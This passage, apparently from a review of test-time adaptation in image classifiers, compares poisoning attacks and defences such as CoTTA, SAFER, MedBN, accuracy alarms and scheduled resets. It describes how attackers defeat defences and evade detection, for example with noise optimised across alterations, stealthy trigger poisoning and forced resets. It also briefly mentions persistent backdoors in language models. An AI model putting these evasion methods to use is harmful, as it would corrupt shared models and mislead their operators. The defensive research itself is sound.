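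Suppose each image is a single number, and the model calls everything below 1 a dog and everything above 1 a cat. It mistakes a cat with a value of 0.9 for a dog. If the altered copies of this image scatter around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37% of them land above 1, where the model would have correctly called them cats. Training teaches it to call those copies dogs too. About 2% land above 1.5, well inside the cat region. Doubling the standard deviation raises these shares to 43% and 16%, so stronger alterations spread the mistake further into the cat region.

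How a method uses the altered copies may also matter. CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions on them to label the original image. The method that Hoang and colleagues tested trains the student on the copies. Averaging can correct a wrong label, while training on the copies applies the same label to more images even if it is wrong. This could explain why CoTTA was among the most resistant methods in both papers even though it uses strong alterations.

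Hoang and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that their attack can succeed only against methods that use random alterations. EATA doesn't train on altered copies, but its error still rose by 13 points on CIFAR-100-C. The one-class stream may have caused some of that increase.

### Poison that survives alteration

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) provides direct evidence that smoothing an image can weaken pixel noise. It tests TENT on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using pixel noise crafted on a surrogate model with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The paper's defence, SAFER, makes four altered copies of each image, each with some blurring or removal of fine detail. It then compares the original and the four copies, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and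 takes a weighted average of the remaining predictions.

| TENT's accuracy on PACS (%) | No attack | Every image attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.35 | 27.83 |
| Blur | 85.05 | 37.60 |
| Removal of fine detail | 83.55 | 65.86 |
| JPEG compression | 84.59 | 75.82 |
| SAFER | 84.55 | 79.83 |

Blurring alone helped only a little, but JPEG compression restored most of the lost accuracy. These figures measure accuracy on the attacked images, so they support the idea that altering the images weakens pixel noise, but they don't show that it protects other users.

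An attacker who expects the alterations can prepare by optimising the noise across many random ones. Koziak and Guo also tried this attack, and it broke SAFER's protection.

Similarly, Nguyen and Nguyen raised the success rate of their trigger attack on CoTTA from about 13% to about 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping the poisoned images. They attribute CoTTA's initial resistance to its averaged weights, and suggest that the altered images produced more consistent gradients, which built up in the average.

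CoTTA's averaging of predictions over altered copies of each image may explain its resistance better than its weight averaging does. The attack works through the statistics of the shared batch, and Nguyen and Nguyen crafted it on the original model. CoTTA's weight-averaged teacher changes slowly and stays close to that model, so weight averaging alone should do little to stop the attack. Altering the images before averaging the predictions could stop it by disturbing the poison, but would be less effective against poison that survived alteration. The experiment tested CoTTA as a whole, so it doesn't show which part was responsible.

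Using altered copies of an image need not reduce accuracy in ordinary use. In CoTTA's original tests, they lowered error by about one percentage point. The main drawback is computing time. CoTTA makes 32 extra predictions for each uncertain image, and SAFER processes five versions of every image, which takes roughly five times as much computation. When there was no attack, SAFER also lowered TENT's accuracy by less than a point on PACS, but by about 5 points on the artwork in OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects.

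### Averaging weights in a teacher

TENT uses the same weights to make a prediction and to learn from it, so a harmful update immediately affects the next prediction it learns from. Learning from a teacher's labels weakens this feedback, because the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's and change more slowly. Suppose poison moves the student's weights by s in the same direction in each of ten updates. With an averaging factor of 0.999, the student has then moved by 10s, but the teacher has moved by only about 0.055s. The teacher's labels have barely changed, so they can still correct the student.

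The ablations by Hoang and colleagues fit this account. Their attack did less damage when the pseudo-labels came from the teacher rather than the student, which they attribute to the teacher's more accurate labels. Slower averaging also reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Repeated mistakes can still affect the model because the teacher may misclassify the same images as the student, and slow averaging does not correct a label that was wrong from the start.

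An operator can slow the teacher only so far, because with an averaging factor of 1 the weights that supply the answers never adapt. A moderate setting can still be useful. In CoTTA's original tests, the teacher alone had an error rate more than 2 percentage points lower than continual TENT's.

CoTTA's resistance was less useful in Hoang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100-C, where CoTTA did worse than the unadapted model even without an attack. The attack raised EATA's error much more than CoTTA's, but EATA's error under attack was still slightly lower.

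### Returning to the source weights

Random restoration was the only protection that Su and colleagues also tested alone. Their table doesn't mark entropy minimisation as active in that test, but without some form of learning there would have been nothing to restore. Compared with unprotected entropy minimisation, restoration lowered benign error by 24 points under the balanced attack and 23 under the high-entropy attack. Against confident errors, it worked better than the threshold because it undoes harmful updates however confident the predictions behind them were.

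Restoration also limits how far steady poisoning can move the weights. If every update moves a weight by s in the same direction and each weight then has a 1% chance of returning to its source value, its expected distance from that value, D, settles where

D = 0.99·(D + s)

which gives D = 99s. Without restoration, the distance would keep growing. ROID's mixing of source weights into the model has the same limit if each mixture contains 1% source weights. The difference is that mixing pulls every weight back slightly, while restoration resets a few completely.

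This limit may explain why restoration did not help once the other protections were in place. If those protections already keep s small, the weights stay near the source model without restoration. Adding it raised the error slightly, by 0.2 points under the balanced attack and 0.5 under the high-entropy attack. Restoration undoes useful learning along with the damage, although it lowered error by about a point in CoTTA's original tests.

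Hoang and colleagues tried three other ways of keeping a model close to the source model: retraining it on some of the original training images, keeping its features near the source model's typical features for each class, and mixing the source model's weights into its own. All three appeared to reduce the damage from reused mistakes, but none eliminated it. Retraining requires the operator to keep training images, which test-time adaptation normally avoids doing.

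Anchoring may be less effective against this attack because the source model often makes the same mistakes as the adapting model. If the source model also mistakes a blurry cat for a dog, an anchor based on its predictions supports the wrong label. This could help explain why PeTTA, which has such an anchor, was stable on long streams but vulnerable to reused mistakes.

### Protecting the batch statistics

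None of these protections directly prevents poisoned images from distorting the statistics of a shared batch. Park and colleagues addressed this with median batch normalisation (MedBN), which replaces each feature's mean with its median. MedBN still calculates the variance as the average squared distance from the median.

Suppose five images give a feature the values 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The mean and median are both 2, and the image with the value 3 is normalised to +1.58. If an attacker changes one of the 2s to 10, the mean rises to 3.6, and ordinary normalisation gives the image with the value 3 a score of −0.18. The median stays at 2, so MedBN, which centres on the median, gives it +0.28. This score keeps its original sign but is much smaller, because the 10 still inflates the variance. Park and colleagues also tried a more robust measure of spread, but it reduced accuracy substantially.

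In tests with 20% of each batch poisoned, MedBN cut the success rate of the targeted attack on TENT from 72.4% to 18.4% on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, with 10% poisoned, the rate fell from 91.5% to 0.4%. Without an attack, MedBN slightly raised the error of a model that only recomputed its statistics on CIFAR-10-C, from 14.9% to 15.2%. The increase was larger on ImageNet-C, from 66.6% to 69.6%.

Later attacks largely bypassed this protection. A small change in one image usually doesn't change the median, so an attacker who crafts poison through MedBN gets little guidance about which pixels to change. Rifat and colleagues crafted their images with ordinary batch normalisation, and the images still worked against models using MedBN. Nguyen and Nguyen did the same, and their trigger attack succeeded 72% to 84% of the time. The early results therefore depended heavily on how the attacker crafted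 the poison.

MedBN also requires most of the batch to be benign, so it would not protect a model when an attacker fills a whole batch. Su and colleagues test this kind of attack, in which the damage comes through the model's weights.

Another option is to combine the batch's statistics with those from training, which the attacker can't change, as Wu and colleagues proposed. Rifat and colleagues tested this against the Feature Collapse Attack. Even the strongest setting they tried removed only 4.4 of the 18.2 points that the attack had added to TENT's error. Relying more heavily on the training statistics would further limit the poison's effect, but it would also limit how much the model can adapt to fog or noise.

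## Whether the operator would notice and reset the model

Restoring the source weights removes any damage an attack has done to them, even if the model could never have recovered by adapting to benign images. How long the damage lasts therefore depends on whether the operator notices it or resets the model on a schedule. A reset doesn't stop poison that works through shared batch statistics, because the next poisoned batch distorts those statistics again.

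Without labels, the operator cannot measure accuracy directly. The main substitutes are the model's confidence in its predictions and how often it predicts each class.

### Warning signs without labels

An adapting model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of estimating that accuracy without labels. Over the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, both TENT and EATA failed, and estimates based on average confidence were wrong by 58 points for TENT and 77 for EATA. The models became more certain as they failed, so an operator watching entropy would have thought they were improving.

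The mix of predicted classes is more informative. Lim and colleagues found that the concentration of ETA's predictions on a hard CCC run closely tracked its accuracy, with an absolute correlation of 0.88. But when there are many classes, it takes more images to notice that the model has stopped predicting one of them. If ten classes are equally common, an accurate model has less than a 5% chance of never predicting a given class in 29 images. With 1,000 classes, the same confidence takes about 3,000 images, or 47 batches of 64.

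The mix of predicted classes can also mislead the operator. If users send many pictures of one class, the model may seem to have collapsed when it hasn't. A model that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would still show a normal mix if both were equally common. The balanced attack by Su and colleagues gives each class its own wrong class, so it might do great harm without changing the mix much.

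Lee and colleagues' own estimate combines the class mix with a test of how stable the predictions are:

error ≈ D · (E_avg / E_max)^(−3)

D is the share of predictions that change when random parts of the network are switched off. E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its maximum. On the same CIFAR-100-C stream, this estimate was off by only 6 points for TENT and 4 for EATA. It can still raise false alarms. If users send pictures from only three of ten classes, in equal numbers, E_avg/E_max is about 0.48 for a confident and correct model, which multiplies D by 9.

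An operator who has kept some labelled source images can also estimate the model's accuracy by testing it on those. In the same experiment, this estimate was within 2 points of the true accuracy for EATA and 11 for TENT. It was off by 38 points for SAR and 46 for CoTTA, which had not failed, because the source images were easier than the corrupted ones. A sudden drop in accuracy on the source images would still be a useful warning.

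In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) built a formal alarm that uses 1,000 labelled source images and the model's uncertainty on the incoming stream. It goes off when a cautious estimate of the model's average error to date is above the source model's error on source data by more than a set tolerance, usually 5 points. On severe Gaussian noise, it went off within 25 batches. It also detected a TENT model that had collapsed to a single class.

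The alarm's guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks, and confident errors make its error estimate too low. The alarm also averages over the whole stream, so a long healthy period delays detection of a recent problem. If a model ran for 1,000 batches at its source error rate and an attack then raised the error by 30 points, the average would take more than 200 further batches to exceed a 5-point tolerance, even if the operator knew the true error. Restarting the average regularly would shorten this delay. Neither Schirmer and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested their methods against an attacker.

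### A label-free attack within one batch

Rifat and colleagues based their Feature Collapse Attack on a pattern seen in well-trained networks, where the final features of each class gather tightly around that class's average. The attack tries to break up these clusters by maximising

L = d(h, μ_c) − d(h, μ_G) + p_c · d(h, h′)

summed over the benign images in the batch. Here h stands for an image's final features before the update and h′ for its features afterwards. The centre of the predicted class is μ_c, the average over the batch is μ_G, and p_c is the probability of the predicted class. The distance d is based on the angle between two sets of features.

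Over 100 steps, the attacker simulates the model's update and adjusts the poisoned pixels to increase L. With 20% of the batch poisoned, the full attack raised TENT's benign error on CIFAR-10-C by about 18 points. The first term alone raised it by about 1 point and the second alone by about 3, so the third accounted for most of the increase. With 5% of the batch poisoned, the full attack raised the error by about 5 points.

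The poisoned images had entropy and gradient sizes similar to those of benign images, so an operator checking either measure image by image would probably miss them. Rifat and colleagues also point out that frequent resets would defeat attacks that build up over several batches, such as the one by Cong and colleagues, but their own attack needs only one batch.

### An attack that hides in the class mix

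Nguyen and Nguyen designed their trigger attack to avoid distorting the mix of predicted classes. It changes predictions only for images that carry the attacker's mark, such as small patches in the corners or a wave pattern over the whole image. An attack that pushes a whole class towards one label makes that label conspicuously common.

The first objective, which takes priority, is a cross-entropy loss that pushes marked pictures towards the chosen label. The second penalises any change that the attack's presence in the batch makes to the model's predictions on ordinary pictures, and it can adjust the direction in which the attack is optimised only within a limited range. In one comparison on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the first objective alone, 38% with the two simply added together, and 91% with the first given priority.

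Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark, the attack succeeded between 79% and 96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted class mix and the normal one was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for class-wide attacks such as a version of the Feature Collapse Attack. Rifat and colleagues designed the original to harm all benign images, whereas Nguyen and Nguyen put its loss into their own framework and directed it at marked pictures.

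Suppose ten classes are equally common and one becomes more frequent at the expense of all the others. A divergence of 0.006 then corresponds to that class rising from 10% of predictions to about 13.5%, and 0.03 to about 18%. In a batch of 200, the class would normally appear about 20 times, give or take 4. The smaller rise brings this to 27, which could easily be chance, and the larger one to 36, which would stand out. Over ten batches, even the smaller rise would be clear to an operator who knew the normal mix. But a service whose users send different pictures from day to day may not have a stable mix to compare against.

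Other signs changed more, including the distribution of prediction entropy. The change measured 0.23 for this attack, compared with 0.16 for an adapted version of Su and colleagues' attack and 0.60 for the adapted Feature Collapse Attack. The stealth objective barely helped here, since the first objective alone gave about the same figure as the full attack in a direct comparison. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test alarms that track changes over time or detect unusual features inside the network.

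The attacker supplied half of every batch in the main experiments, and an operator might notice that much traffic from one source. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, the attack's average success rate fell to about 60%. When the share was usually near 10%, the rate fell to about 38%.

### Stealth and lasting damage

The trigger attack works within a shared batch. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test marked pictures that arrived after the poisoning stopped, so their results are evidence that the attack is stealthy but not that its damage lasts. The stealthy attack by Wu and colleagues has the same limitation.

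None of the attacks on test-time adaptation, from Perry's in 2020 to Nguyen and Nguyen's in 2026, has been shown both to go unnoticed and to do damage that lasts after the attack ends. Hoang and colleagues' attack, which reuses misclassified pictures, perhaps comes closest, because it damages the model by changing its weights and every image looks ordinary. But it fills the stream with one class, which would distort the class mix, and they did not track the model after the attack ended.

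An attack that persists without harming ordinary performance may be possible in other settings. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a hidden trigger in language models that survives later training while answers to ordinary prompts remain good. However, the attacker plants that trigger before the model is released, not through test inputs.

### Resetting on a schedule

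An operator can also limit the damage without detecting it, by resetting the model at regular intervals. Press and colleagues proposed RDumb, which adapts with ETA and restores the source weights every 1,000 batches, or every 64,000 images at 64 images per batch. They intended it as a simple baseline against collapse, not as a defence against attackers.

On the easy, medium and hard CCC runs, RDumb reached 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% accuracy, about 1 to 3.5 points above EATA, the best of the other continual methods tested. Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 batches, so the model spends little time catching up after each reset.

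To choose the interval, Press and colleagues ran ETA on four corruptions that they had set aside for tuning.

| Batches between resets | Images between resets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8,000 | 42.1 |
| 250 | 16,000 | 44.4 |
| 500 | 32,000 | 46.0 |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 46.7 |
| 1,500 | 96,000 | 46.5 |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 46.4 |

Halving the interval from 1,000 to 500 batches cost less than a point of accuracy, but cutting it to 125 cost 4.6 points.

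A full reset also discards what the model has learned about conditions that may return. When Lim and colleagues added RDumb's resets to ROID, accuracy rose by about 3 points on the hard CCC runs but fell slightly on the easier ones. On a stream that visited the same four corruptions twenty times, ROID's accuracy on the last visit was 38.0% without the resets and 35.8% with them.

### How long damage can last between resets

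If the system resets after every N batches, a poisoned batch that arrives i batches after a reset can affect the weights for at most the remaining N − i batches. With N = 1,000, the damage lasts at most 999 batches, or about 500 on average if the poisoned batch arrives at a random time. Processing 1,000 batches takes about 17 minutes at one batch per second and almost 17 hours at one per minute.

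Resetting the model every N batches limits the effect of a single attack, but an attacker who keeps submitting images can repeat the damage after every reset. If the attack takes m poisoned batches, the model can stay damaged for the remaining N − m batches before the next reset. The attack on TENT by Cong and colleagues took 40 poisoned batches. With a reset every 1,000 batches, an attacker repeating it would have to poison 4% of the stream and could leave the model damaged for the other 96%. With a reset every 125 batches, the attacker would have to poison 32% of the stream. These are worst cases, because benign images might repair some of the damage before the next reset.

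Resets can also make the attacker's task easier. An attacker with a copy of the original model knows the target's exact weights just after a reset. In Su and colleagues' tests, poison crafted on the original model did little harm to EATA, probably because the target had already changed, but a reset undoes that change until the model adapts again. For DUA, a reset that also restarted the update schedule would make the running averages easy to disturb again.

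The reset must cover everything that carries over between batches. A system that restored the student but kept a poisoned teacher or memory bank could quickly relearn the same errors.

### Resetting when something looks wrong

Some systems reset only when they detect a problem. Lee and colleagues reset the model when its estimated accuracy over five batches was lower than over the previous five, or when it fell below a fixed minimum. They compared this rule with others on a stream of fifteen corruptions. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the same method without the added resets.

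| Reset rule | TENT (points) | EATA (points) | CoTTA (points) | RoTTA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every batch | +33.6 | +51.3 | +1.7 | −22.6 |
| When entropy is very low | +24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| When the corruption changes | +38.9 | +22.2 | +1.5 | −7.6 |
| When estimated accuracy falls | +36.8 | +48.6 | +1.6 | −6.0 |

SAR's entropy rule did not help EATA, even though EATA had failed badly. The accuracy estimate rescued both failing methods, but unnecessary resets made RoTTA worse.

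Lim and colleagues reset the model when its predictions become more concentrated than their long-run average. They restore only the layers nearest the output, because errors from wrong labels tend to appear there first, but they restore more layers if the concentration has risen sharply. On the stream where ROID reached 38.0% on the last visit, this version reached 43.0%.

Keeping more of what the model has learned could also preserve poison. A partial reset leaves any damage in the earlier layers. Lim and colleagues also pull important weights towards an average of their past values, which might include poisoned ones. Their experiments had no attacker, so it is unclear how much damage would survive.

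An attacker could also trigger resets by sending many pictures of one class. Lim and colleagues found that some unnecessary resets improved accuracy, but an attacker who forced them often enough could keep the model from adapting.
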